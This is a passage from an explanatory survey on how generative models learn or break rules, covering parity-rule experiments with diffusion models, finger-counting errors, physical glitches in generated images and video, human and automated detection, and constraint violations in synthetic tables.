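In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained models on rules of adjustable difficulty and tracked them throughout training. Each picture has 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of equal size. Every group must satisfy a parity rule, such as containing an even number of black pixels. With three pixels per group, there are 12 groups, so a random picture has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being valid.

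In each run, Wang and colleagues recorded the training step $\tau_{\text{rule}}$ at which more than 90% of the generated pictures are valid, and the step $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ at which more than 10% are exact copies of training pictures. If $\tau_{\text{rule}}$ comes first, the model produces pictures that are valid and mostly new between the two steps, a period they call the innovation window.

In a typical run, a diffusion transformer trained on 4,096 pictures for a million steps. With groups of three, the model first learned to make every pixel clearly black or white. After roughly 10,000 steps, the share of valid pictures jumped from almost none to almost all. Copying began several hundred thousand steps later.

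$\tau_{\text{rule}}$ rose steeply with group size, from about 1,000 steps for groups of two to 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Groups of six were at the edge of what the models could learn. No model learned groups of nine or more within a million steps, and the valid pictures they produced late in training were either copies or valid by chance.

The rule had little effect on when copying began. That depended mainly on the number of training pictures, $N$:

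$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\,N^{1.14}.$$

This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. Copying begins roughly when the model has trained on each picture a certain number of times, which takes longer with more pictures. Larger models reached both moments sooner, so a larger model does not necessarily have a longer innovation window. Even the largest, with about 130 million parameters, failed on groups of nine.

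More data can make a harder rule learnable by delaying copying, even though it does little to speed up the learning. Models that learned groups of six usually needed on the order of 100,000 steps. With 1,024 or 2,048 pictures, models started copying before they had learned the rule, but with 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384, they had enough time to learn it first.

However, when Wang and colleagues repeated some of these runs, the results varied. One of three runs with 4,096 pictures never learned the rule for groups of six, and neither did two of three runs with 65,536. Copying cannot explain the failures with 65,536 pictures, because according to the formula it would start only after more than 10 million steps, long after training ended. More data delays copying, but whether a model learns a rule near the limit still seems to depend partly on chance.

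This fits the shadow experiment, where ten times more data made no difference. Its longest run used each picture 4,000 times, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments copying began only after roughly 10,000 uses or more. The networks are different, so the comparison is loose, but the shadow model had probably stopped improving for some reason other than copying. If so, using more data to delay copying would not have helped.

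A model could pass the parity test by learning the valid patterns as a list, without anything that amounts to counting. A group of six pixels has only 32 valid patterns, and each appears about 768 times in 4,096 training pictures. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the models had learned more than such a list. For groups of up to 12 pixels, most of the valid groups that the models generated had appeared in training, and the new pictures were new combinations of old groups.

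They also examined how the learned score changed during training. Each black-and-white picture is a corner of a 36-dimensional cube, and early in training every corner attracts the noisy pictures around it about equally. Around $\tau_{\text{rule}}$, the valid corners start to attract pictures from a wider region, and the regions around invalid corners shrink. Around $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, the corners that are training pictures begin to take over the regions of neighbouring valid corners that are not training pictures. The share of invalid pictures also rises slightly at this stage. A noisy picture moving towards a distant training picture can pass close to an invalid corner and get stuck there as the noise fades.

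Next-token models went through the same sequence faster. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-style transformer to generate the same pictures one pixel at a time, and it too learned groups of up to six pixels. Its errors fell first on the last pixel of each group, which makes sense because the earlier pixels determine it. Copying began at about $2.1\,N^{0.97}$ steps for $N$ training pictures, or around 6,700 steps for 4,096 pictures, and within a few thousand more steps nearly all its output was copied. The researchers suggest that diffusion models copy later because training adds fresh noise to a picture each time, which acts like extra data.

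### Why counting pixels is easier than parity

Models can learn a rule quickly even when it connects many pixels. When the rule was that exactly $K$ of the 36 pixels must be white, which connects all 36, the models learned it in about 1,000 steps, as fast as parity in groups of two. This held for every $K$ that Wang and colleagues tried, from 3 to 18.

They trace the difference to the form of the rule. A count is a sum. If a half-finished picture has too much white in it, every pixel should move slightly towards black, and the network needs only the total to work this out. Parity behaves like a product, in which changing any one factor reverses the answer. Suppose the noise leaves each pixel identifiable with 80% reliability. The chance of correctly inferring one pixel from the others in a group of $G$ is then

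$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(0.6)^{G-1},$$

where 0.6 is $2 \times 0.8 - 1$. That comes to 80% for groups of two, 68% for three, 54% for six and 50.8% for nine. In a group of nine, the other pixels give almost no help until they are nearly free of noise, and by then the missing pixel is usually clear as well. So the rule leaves only a faint trace in the training signal, much like the last pixel of the shadow.

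Wang and colleagues trained models on 6-by-6 grids of six symbols. When each symbol only had to appear once in every row, the models learned the rule in about 1,000 steps. A Latin square also requires each symbol to appear once in every column, and a Sudoku adds the same requirement for blocks of six cells. The models produced many new valid grids of both kinds, but they learned more slowly and made more errors, and they got the rows right well before the columns. Rules that are easy alone can evidently be hard to satisfy together. But the number of rules alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since the models did better on Sudoku than on Latin squares in the main run.

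### Why training can leave the parts separate

Lu and colleagues attribute the separately drawn brackets to the independence of any two symbols, and they support this explanation with a proof about a two-layer network trained on a parity rule. If each output depends only on the corresponding input, the network can learn the rule only by strengthening the weights that connect outputs to other inputs. Training changes each of these weights according to an average over the training data. That average is exactly zero because any two symbols are independent, so the weights don't change. They also prove that early in training, a wide network with very small initial weights comes close to a state where each output depends only on the corresponding input.

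This may be why models learn parity much more slowly in groups of three than in groups of two. In a group of two, the pixels always match, so each predicts the other, but in a group of three, any two pixels are independent. The result concerns a simplified network, and real networks can still learn such rules, as Wang and colleagues' models did for groups of three and four.

A model can start using the rest of the picture without learning the rule. In the four-digit task, the transformer began to do so between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps. Its share of valid pictures rose sharply at the same time, but almost entirely because it copied combinations from its training pictures. With eight brackets instead of 16, a convolutional network with attention eventually learned to copy its training pictures, but a quarter of its output still broke the rule.

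Lu and colleagues found the same stages with pictures of 1,000 common English words and 1,000 Chinese characters, although letters in real words are not independent. The models first drew blurry shapes, then clear letters in meaningless combinations, and finally copies. Estimates suggest that two large generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, also rely heavily on nearby parts of the picture when they draw text.

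Lu and colleagues conclude from the digits that a diffusion model without prior knowledge of the rule can only go straight from breaking it to copying its training examples, but Wang and colleagues found a long period in between when models did neither. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. Sixteen brackets form a single parity group of 16, well beyond the size that any of Wang and colleagues' models could learn, and the digit task offered only 470 combinations to learn from.

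### Counting fingers, mugs and clocks

Real objects bring back a difficulty that fixed pixels avoid, because a model has to form the things before anyone can count them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often models draw the wrong number. They used three training sets:

- 30,000 pictures of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, with at most one of each and at least one shape in total
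- 30,000 computer-rendered pictures of a mug, an apple and a clock on a table, under the same rule
- 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers

A generated picture counts as an error if it shows a number of objects that never occurs in the training set. Some real hands have six fingers, but none in this training set do, so a generated hand with six fingers is an error. For hands, one network first removed pictures too deformed for the fingers to be counted, and another counted the fingertips in the rest. The first agreed with human judgement over 96% of the time and the second over 99%. This method misses some impossible hands, such as one with two thumbs and three fingers, because they still have five fingertips.

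The table shows the percentage of all generated pictures with each kind of failure. DPM-Solver-2 is a fast sampler. Like DDIM, it adds no new noise, but it calculates each step more accurately.

| Sampler | Steps | Shapes, wrong number | Objects, wrong number | Hands, wrong number | Hands, too deformed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 25 | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 |
| DDIM | 100 | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 |
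| DPM-Solver-2 | 25 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 |
| DPM-Solver-2 | 100 | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 |

More steps reduced the errors for shapes and objects but seemed to increase them for hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies. Most of the increase has a simpler explanation. With more steps, fewer hands are too deformed to count, and some of the newly countable hands have the wrong number of fingers. Among countable hands, the error rate with DDIM barely changes, from 15.8% at 25 steps to 16.3% at 100.

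DDPM did best throughout, with errors in about 11% of countable hands. This agrees with Ashiq and colleagues' finding that fresh noise helps samples leave the gaps between clusters. But DDPM also took at least ten times as many steps, and Fu and colleagues did not run the other samplers for 1,000 steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from fresh noise and how much from extra steps. The starting noise also mattered a little. A slight trace of a training picture remains even after all 1,000 noising steps, and starting from a noised training picture instead of pure noise cut DDIM's errors on shapes at 25 steps from 3.47% to 2.43%.

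Networks can easily learn to make exactly $K$ pixels white and still have these error rates, because fingers are harder to add up than pixels. Pixels have fixed places, so their total is available at every step. A finger can be anywhere in the picture, and while the noise is strong it may be unclear whether a pale streak will become one finger, two or none.

Fu and colleagues therefore trained the model to generate each photograph together with a mask, a simpler image that shows only the hand's silhouette. With DPM-Solver-2 at 50 steps, the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers fell from 15.99% to 9.66%, and the share too deformed to count fell from 7.22% to 4.63%. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since this model trained for 120,000 steps and the ordinary one for 80,000. Its FID was worse, at 32.07 against 23.42, so choosing between the two models by FID would have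 meant picking the one that made more finger mistakes.

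## How often do generated pictures and videos break physical rules, and who notices?

Extra fingers were the best-known flaw of early image generators, and bad hands were still common in 2024. That year, for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues made more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept the 450 most convincing. Of the 218 that viewers had most trouble recognising as generated, 51.4% had an anatomical flaw, such as a malformed hand or an overlong neck. A functional flaw, meaning an object that could not work or made no sense, appeared in 58.7%. Examples include a guitar with slack strings and a backpack strap that merged into a jacket.

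The researchers classed errors in only 20 of the 218 pictures as violations of physics, such as shadows pointing in diverging directions or a reflection facing the wrong way. But they could count only the errors they noticed, and shadows and perspective are hard to check by eye.

### Shadows and vanishing points

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, used programs to look for errors of this kind. They first trained an ordinary image classifier to separate real photographs from the output of Kandinsky 3, a diffusion model. For the test set, they kept only the pictures that the classifier got wrong or could not classify with confidence. This removed most pictures whose texture or colour showed that they were generated.

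They then trained three more classifiers that did not receive the pictures themselves. The first received only the outlines of objects and their shadows. The second received a map of how each point was oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points, where parallel lines in a scene appear to meet. The third received only the straight line segments in the picture.

The researchers measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97 across all their tests. On the indoor pictures where the ordinary classifier did little better than guessing (0.51), the classifier that used only line segments scored 0.82. On the matching outdoor pictures, the one that used perspective maps scored 0.84. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures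 also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3, Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on pictures from DeepFloyd.

However, geometry can be unusual without being impossible. A generator that mostly showed rooms straight on would differ from real photographs even if every room could exist. Sarkar and colleagues reduced this problem by generating pictures from captions of the real ones, but captions rarely specify the camera angle. When they mapped the areas that influenced the classifiers most, they found chairs with shadows from different light sources and walls that broke the rules of perspective. So the classifiers rely partly on real violations, but an AUC of 0.82 doesn't measure how many pictures contain one.

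Sarkar and colleagues speculated that more data would not fix these errors and that generators would need a new structure. Lighting, at least, has since improved a lot. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) photographed indoor scenes with a floor lamp on and off, producing about 1,000 pairs. They gave six image-editing models one photograph from each pair, asked them to switch the lamp on or off, and compared the result with the other photograph.

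A direct comparison would be unfair, because an edit can be physically correct with a brighter bulb or a different camera exposure. Let $L$ be the light that the lamp really adds and $I_{\text{off}}$ the photograph with the lamp off. A correct edit then has the form

$$I_{\text{edit}} = C\,L + K\,I_{\text{off}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{I_{\text{edit}}}{I_{\text{off}}} = C\,\frac{L}{I_{\text{off}}} + K,$$

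where the model is free to choose the bulb's strength and colour, $C$, and the exposure and colour balance, $K$. For the real photograph, the same ratio has $C = K = 1$. The two ratios therefore differ only in scale and offset. Küchler and colleagues remove both by subtracting the median of each ratio image and dividing by the median distance from it. The average difference that remains is the error, which is zero for a perfect edit.

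Google's Nano Banana Pro had the lowest error, at 0.81 for switching the lamp on and 0.77 for switching it off, compared with 2.34 and 1.89 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Küchler and colleagues call the best models remarkably consistent with real physics. The errors were largest where little of the lamp's light reached, and no model handled a glass cabinet full of glasses well. Some edits were plainly impossible. Flux 2 Max, for example, turned off the lamp but left the shadows that a staircase had cast in the lamp's light.

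The scores leave out the worst fifth of each model's edits, to exclude cases where the model misinterpreted the request. The task also supplies a real photograph, so the room's geometry is already correct and the lamp's position is visible. The result therefore shows that a model can predict how light would fall in a given scene, which is easier than generating a consistent scene from scratch.

### The hardest prompts for current image generators

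Models still fail often when they generate from a demanding prompt alone. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts in nine areas. Examples include 23 dice that add up to 131, and water jets from different heights that land in different places. To grade a picture, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) draws boxes around the dice, or extends a line from a pointer, and checks that the marks are in the right place. An ordinary program then does the counting or the geometry. If the marks keep failing the check, the picture is not scored.

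The table shows the percentage of scored pictures that met every requirement, for three of the areas and for all nine together.

| System | Quantity and precision | Physical consistency | Space and perspective | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
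| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.8 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

OpenAI's image generators have improved with each release, but less in physics than in perspective. Physical consistency rose from 5.1 to 8.1, a difference of about three pictures given an average of 89 prompts per area.

These figures can't be turned into violation rates, because a picture can fail the prompt without showing anything impossible. Twenty-two dice on a table, for example, are physically possible. Following a prompt can also make a picture less realistic. One prompt is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Compass needles point roughly north and the sun usually sets roughly in the west, so in most places a picture that matched this prompt would be less realistic than one with the needle pointing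 elsewhere.

In the two bottom rows, the same image generator did three times as well on physical consistency when a language model rewrote the prompts, so much of its trouble must lie in working out what the picture should show. *OmniPhys* (2026) concentrates on this step, with 1,551 prompts that leave the physical outcome unstated. Nano Banana Pro beat open models such as Qwen-Image on all three of its measures. With rewritten prompts, however, the image generator's perspective score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. A prompt can specify where the water should land, but it would have to be very long to specify every line in a street.

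GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate system in the test because it wrote a program to draw the picture, which let it calculate positions and give each object exact coordinates. Hu and colleagues note that the results are less pleasing to look at, so it is also one of the less plausible systems.

None of the nine areas focuses on anatomy or working mechanisms, so the scores are of little use for estimating how often current generators draw a malformed hand or an unplayable guitar.

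### Physical glitches in video

Video adds rules about what can happen from one moment to the next. In *Physion-Eval*, published in March 2026, Zhang, Jing and colleagues began with real clips, so every scene they tested was known to be possible. They took 1,734 third-person clips from WISA-80K, a dataset covering 17 kinds of physical process in mechanics, heat and optics. They removed clips that were crowded, reversed, animated or made up of several shots, then balanced the rest so that each process appeared about equally often. Another 752 clips came from EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person kitchen recordings, and showed actions such as cutting and pouring.

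Five generators produced the rest of each clip from its first frame and a caption. Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering then searched the results for glitches. Two annotators examined each video independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators recorded the time of each glitch to a tenth of a second, categorized it, explained what was wrong, and rated its severity from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5.

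These are the percentages of videos with at least one glitch:

| Generator | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8 | 96.4 |
| Sora 2 | 79.2 | 96.6 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| All five | 83.3 | 93.5 |

In one video, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and then grows as it melts. In another, a hydraulic press crushes an object, which then partly recovers its shape. A dropped plate ends up intact.

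Zhang and colleagues chose scenes that center on a physical process and gave rare processes as much weight as common ones, so the 83.3% and 93.5% are not rates for ordinary video. The generators did well with calm scenes such as a sunset or a steady flame, so someone who mostly asks for those would see far fewer glitches. The definition of a glitch is also broad and includes barely noticeable ones. In both kinds of video, one of the two most common categories was an abrupt change in an object's texture or fine detail between frames. No real object changes this way, but that is a different sort of failure from ignoring gravity.

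To find out what ordinary viewers notice, Zhang and colleagues recruited 16 people without training and collected about 12,000 judgments. Half the clips were real. The other half were generated, and the researchers had chosen them because they contained clear glitches. Viewers had to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear problem. The result is Youden's $J$,

$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G,$$

where $\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers accepted as realistic and $\pi_G$ is the share of generated ones. Perfect viewers would score 100 points, and viewers who could not tell the difference would score 0.

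Across generators, $J$ ranged from 24.9 to 37.1 points for third-person videos and from 48.4 to 61.8 for first-person ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reliable detection, which seems generous for the third-person videos. Viewers who accepted 95% of the real clips and 70% of the flawed ones would get a $J$ of 25. Telling viewers to accept doubtful cases probably lowered the scores, but the flaws were supposed to be clear.

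Ten vision-language models did worse at judging the same kind of clips, with best scores of 19.1 points for third-person videos and 9.8 for first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the problem in 74.4% of the flawed third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones. Showing the models more frames or giving them more time to reason made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to explain what was wrong with the melting ice, it described a shadow that was not there.

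This makes it hard to interpret the much better results from some automated tests. In *SemComp-Bench*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to show the outcome of everyday tasks, such as folding a banknote into a turtle. A vision-language model found no clear physical violation in 78% to 94% of the videos. One version of Wan 2.2 passed 91% of the time, although the experts in *Physion-Eval* found glitches in 90% of Wan 2.2's third-person videos.

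Easier scenes must explain part of that contrast, especially since Tu and colleagues did not require the folding itself to appear. A lenient judge probably explains some of the rest. CogVideoX1.5 had the best score for physics but the worst for visual clarity, and a judge can't penalize a violation that is too blurred to see.

### Scoring looks and physics separately

A single glitch rate counts a flickering texture and an unbreakable plate equally. Two later benchmarks give a more detailed breakdown, one using human ratings and the other mainly measurements.

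*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) tests video models on 13 physical laws in solid mechanics, fluids and optics. Each of its 250 prompts states the expected outcome. If a prompt says only that a ball rolls across a table, a model can end the video before anything difficult happens, so the *PhyGround* prompt adds that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. After a short training session, annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that applied to it. They separately rated whether the video matched the prompt, whether events happened in a sensible order, and whether objects kept their appearance and continued to exist.

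The researchers recruited 459 annotators and kept the ratings of 352 after checking for careless answers. Random halves of this group ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.93). Veo 3.1 and the largest version of Wan 2.2 tied for first place with an overall score of 3.28 out of 5. Veo scored well above Wan on fluids (3.65 against 3.18) but slightly below it on solids (3.12 against 3.23). Across all eight generators, solids were the hardest domain, with an average of 2.79, compared with 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for optics.

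Separate ratings for each physical law are more informative than one overall impression, but they are still impressions. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of them with measurements. Specialised vision programs estimate the depth of a scene and follow each object's position, rotation and speed through the video. Calculations then test whether, for example, momentum or energy is conserved. Of the 25 physical measures, 17 are entirely numerical, four rely on a vision-language model, and four combine the two. Visual quality and adherence to the prompt each have their own score.

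These are the scores out of 100 for four of the six generators when they worked from text alone:

| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Geometry | Materials, heat and light | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
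| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |

Wan2.2 looks better and follows prompts better than Wan2.1, but it scores lower on three of the four physical groups. It also looks as good as Seedance 2.5 but scores 29 points lower on materials, heat and light. MiniMax H3 has the lowest visual quality of all six generators but the second-highest score for mechanics.

Across the six generators, visual quality correlates only weakly with the average of the four physical scores, at about 0.3. Six generators are too few for a reliable estimate, but this is far below WBench's 0.84, which was probably raised somewhat by a physical score that partly measured appearance.

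Seedance 2.5 ranks first overall but scores only 30.0 for mechanics and conservation. Chen and colleagues set by hand the thresholds that turn measurements into scores, so this doesn't mean that 30% of its videos obey the laws. A generator may also lose points when the vision programs misjudge depth or lose track of an object. To check the scores, ten people rated a sample of videos on every physical measure, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the automatic scores.

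In a separate comparison on the same physical measures, the numerical scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for direct scores from a vision-language model, which gave full marks 73.7% of the time. Automated scores can also be too low. Lin and colleagues describe a video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People rated the reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on human ratings gave it 4.

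### What people catch and what they miss

People need time to find flaws in a still picture. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, 50,444 visitors to a public website judged whether pictures were real or generated. In the main phase, they judged about 76% of generated pictures and 74% of real ones correctly, leaving out the pictures that nearly everyone got right. The website sometimes limited viewing time, and accuracy on generated pictures was 72% with one second and 82% with 20 seconds. Between those two times, the share of generated pictures that most viewers took for real fell from 43% to 17%.

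The researchers had hand-picked these pictures. When they generated hundreds more from the same prompts without selecting among them, 84% were easier to recognise as generated than the hand-picked version. A deceptive picture online has usually been through a similar selection, since someone decided it was good enough to post.

Viewers tend to look for flaws in bodies. A language model sorted the 34,675 comments in which people explained their suspicions, and 61% mentioned anatomy, while 21% mentioned functional flaws, meaning objects that could not work. Yet functional flaws were more common than anatomical ones among the 218 hardest pictures. The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier pictures, but the timing results also suggest that functional flaws are harder to notice. Viewers' accuracy after one second was lowest for pictures with these flaws (55%), and it improved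 the most when they had unlimited time. Viewers already know what a hand looks like, but to spot a badly strung tennis racket they have to know something about rackets and look away from the player's face.

Viewers were asked whether a picture was generated. This is easier in one way than judging whether the scene could exist, because a viewer can answer correctly from waxy-looking skin without noticing the shadows. When shown real photographs, viewers wrongly called them generated about a quarter of the time.

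Inconsistent lighting is hard to see even for people who are looking for it. In earlier experiments, people immediately spotted an object lit from a different side than the rest, but the objects were similar and arranged in regular arrays. Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha removed that regularity in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (2005), and the odd object became very difficult to find. People also did badly with altered photographs of real scenes. The researchers concluded that the visual system estimates the direction of the light in each place but does not check that the estimates agree across the scene.

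This is much like looking at the Penrose triangle one corner at a time. Viewers are therefore especially likely to miss the errors a generator makes by treating distant parts separately.

In third-person videos, the untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval* were generally good at catching errors in how solid objects moved or changed shape, and worse at catching errors in optics and heat. In first-person videos, they did best with cutting, breaking and soft materials. They also noticed more errors when the process was fast. People would be expected to do best with errors like these. A spoon that passes through a bowl, for example, breaks a rule in one place within a second or so. The viewer is probably already watching that place and doesn't have to compare different parts of the scene.

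Automated judges also have trouble assessing lighting. Küchler and colleagues showed two of them pairs of images, each with a real photograph and a model's edit, and asked which had the more realistic lighting. GPT-5.5 chose the real photograph over Nano Banana Pro's edit 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. Both judges preferred Flux 2 Max's edits to the real photographs more than 70% of the time, although Flux 2 Max had roughly twice the error of Nano Banana Pro.

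If neither people nor automated judges notice bad lighting, their ratings will overstate how well generators follow the rules of light. Optics had the highest average of the three domains in *PhyGround*, where all the scores came from human ratings. Generators may be better at light than at collisions, as the lamp experiment would suggest, but some of that lead could come from mistakes the annotators missed. The group scores in *PVBench* can't resolve this because they combine light and shadow with heat, magnetism and melting.

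## How can a synthetic table match the statistics and contain impossible rows?

Tables avoid most of the measurement problems of pictures and video. Nobody has to notice a shadow or count fingers, because each rule is a short formula that a program can apply to every row. Suppose a generator trained on a shop's records produces these four orders:

| Order | Unit price | Quantity | Subtotal | Ordered | Delivered |
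|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | 2 | £20 | 3 May | 9 May |
| 2 | £5 | 3 | £12 | 4 May | 8 May |
| 3 | £8 | 5 | £40 | 7 May | 5 May |
| 4 | £12 | 1 | £15 | 10 May | 12 May |

Order 3 arrived two days before the customer placed it, and orders 2 and 4 have subtotals that don't equal price times quantity. Swapping the delivery dates of orders 1 and 3, and the subtotals of orders 2 and 4, would make every row possible and leave each column with the same values. Any statistic that describes one column at a time, such as an average or a histogram, would therefore be the same before and after the swaps.

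In *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026) use a similar order table to explain three kinds of rule. An equation determines one number from others, such as the subtotal from the price and quantity. A linear inequality sets a limit, such as that the delivery date can't be earlier than the order date. A logical dependency restricts which categories can go together. For example, a ZIP code determines the state, and a paid order for a digital product can be delivered by email, download or in an app, but not by van.

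### How small errors add up

Suppose every row must satisfy 50 rules, and a generator's rows satisfy each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 61% of the rows ($0.99^{50}$) are fully valid. For 99% of the rows to be valid, they would have to satisfy each rule 99.98% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent. If each of the 50 rules is broken by 1% of rows, the valid share of the table can range from 50%, when no row breaks more than one rule, to 99%, when the same rows break them all.

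*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) tested five generators on six real datasets, each with 4 to 31 linear rules. One rule, in a dataset of intensive-care patients, was that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading could not be below their lowest. The table shows the percentage of generated rows that broke at least one rule.

| Dataset | Rules | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE |
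|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web pages | 8 | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Intensive-care patients | 31 | 98.2 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 78.2 |
| Loans | 4 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| Home credit lines | 7 | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 55.5 | 47.3 |
| Faulty steel plates | 4 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| News articles | 5 | 45.6 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 44.8 |

The intensive-care data show how errors accumulate. The average row from TVAE broke 21% of the 31 rules. If the violations were independent and equally common, about 99.9% of the rows would be invalid, which is the rate Stoian and colleagues found. The average row from GOGGLE broke 10.6% of the rules. The same calculation predicts that 97% of its rows would be invalid, but only 78.2% were, so its violations must cluster in the same rows.

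The steel data have only four rules, yet all five generators broke at least one of them in most rows, so the number of rules can't be the whole explanation. One rule is that a defect's right edge cannot lie to the left of its left edge. In 68% of the real rows, the two edges are very close together, so a generator that gets such a row slightly wrong can easily reverse them. This is probably a large part of why generators break such simple rules so often.

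The usual statistics were a poor guide to how many invalid rows a generator produced. The Wasserstein distance measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into another, so 0 is a perfect match. On the numerical columns of the intensive-care data, TVAE had the lowest distance of the five generators (0.01) and GOGGLE had by far the highest (0.22), but GOGGLE produced fewer invalid rows than TVAE.

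### Repairing a row

Stoian and colleagues add a constraint layer, an extra step that adjusts each generated row to satisfy the rules. They illustrate it with two rules, $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2 > 5$. For example, $x_1$ could be a patient's highest reading and $x_2$ the lowest. If the generator produces 3 for both, the row satisfies the first rule but breaks the second.

1. The layer works through the columns in a fixed order, here $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Before it repairs anything, it combines the rules to find out what they imply for $x_1$ alone. Since $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, and $x_2$ is above 5, $x_1$ must be above 5 too.
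2. The value 3 is too low for $x_1$, so the layer raises it to just above 5, say 5.1.
3. With $x_1$ settled, $x_2$ has to be above 5 and no higher than 5.1. Its value of 3 also becomes 5.1.

Without the implied rule from the first step, the layer would have left $x_1$ at 3, and no value of $x_2$ could have been both above 5 and at most 3. If the generator had produced 7 and 3 instead, the layer would have kept the 7 and changed only the 3.

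With more columns, the original and implied rules give each column $i$ a lowest allowed value $\ell_i$ and a highest allowed value $u_i$, which depend on the columns already settled. Apart from the small margin needed for strict rules like $x_2 > 5$, the repair is

$$x_i' = \min(\max(x_i, \ell_i),\, u_i).$$

Stoian and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the rules, as long as the rules don't contradict each other. They also prove that a valid row passes through unchanged. The order of the columns affects which values change, so they try to start with the columns the generator already imitates well.

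The layer can be part of the generator during training, or it can repair the rows afterwards. Either way, the violation rate falls to zero. Stoian and colleagues also tested whether the tables became more useful by training ordinary prediction programs on synthetic rows and testing them on real ones. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a program finds with the share of its flagged cases that are relevant (1 is perfect). Training with the layer raised the average F1 for four of the five generators. GOGGLE improved the most, from 0.344 to 0.409, while CTGAN's average stayed almost the same (0.517 and 0.516). Only repairing the rows afterwards changed the averages by 0.005 or less.

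So a table in which nearly every row is impossible can be about as useful for training a predictor as its repaired version. This makes sense if most repairs are small. But the same table could be useless for testing a hospital's software, which might reject every patient record whose lowest reading is above its highest.

Obeying the rules doesn't make a table plausible either. Stoian and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate real rows from generated ones. Even when the generators were trained with the layer, the classifiers could still recognise most of the synthetic rows, with average F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.93. When the layer repaired TVAE's intensive-care table after generation, the violation rate fell from 99.9% to zero, but the Wasserstein distance rose slightly, from 0.01 to 0.02.

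### Rules with "if" and "or"

Linear inequalities can't express every rule. In a dataset on cervical cancer, a patient who smokes more than zero packs of cigarettes a day must also have a 1 in the column for smokers. A row with 0 packs and a 0 is valid, and so is a row with 2 packs and a 1. Any set of linear inequalities that allows both rows also allows every point on the straight line between them, including the midpoint, which is invalid because it has 1 pack and a smoking status of one half.

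*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer so that each rule is a list of inequalities, at least one of which must hold. The smoking rule becomes "packs at most 0, or smoker at least 1".

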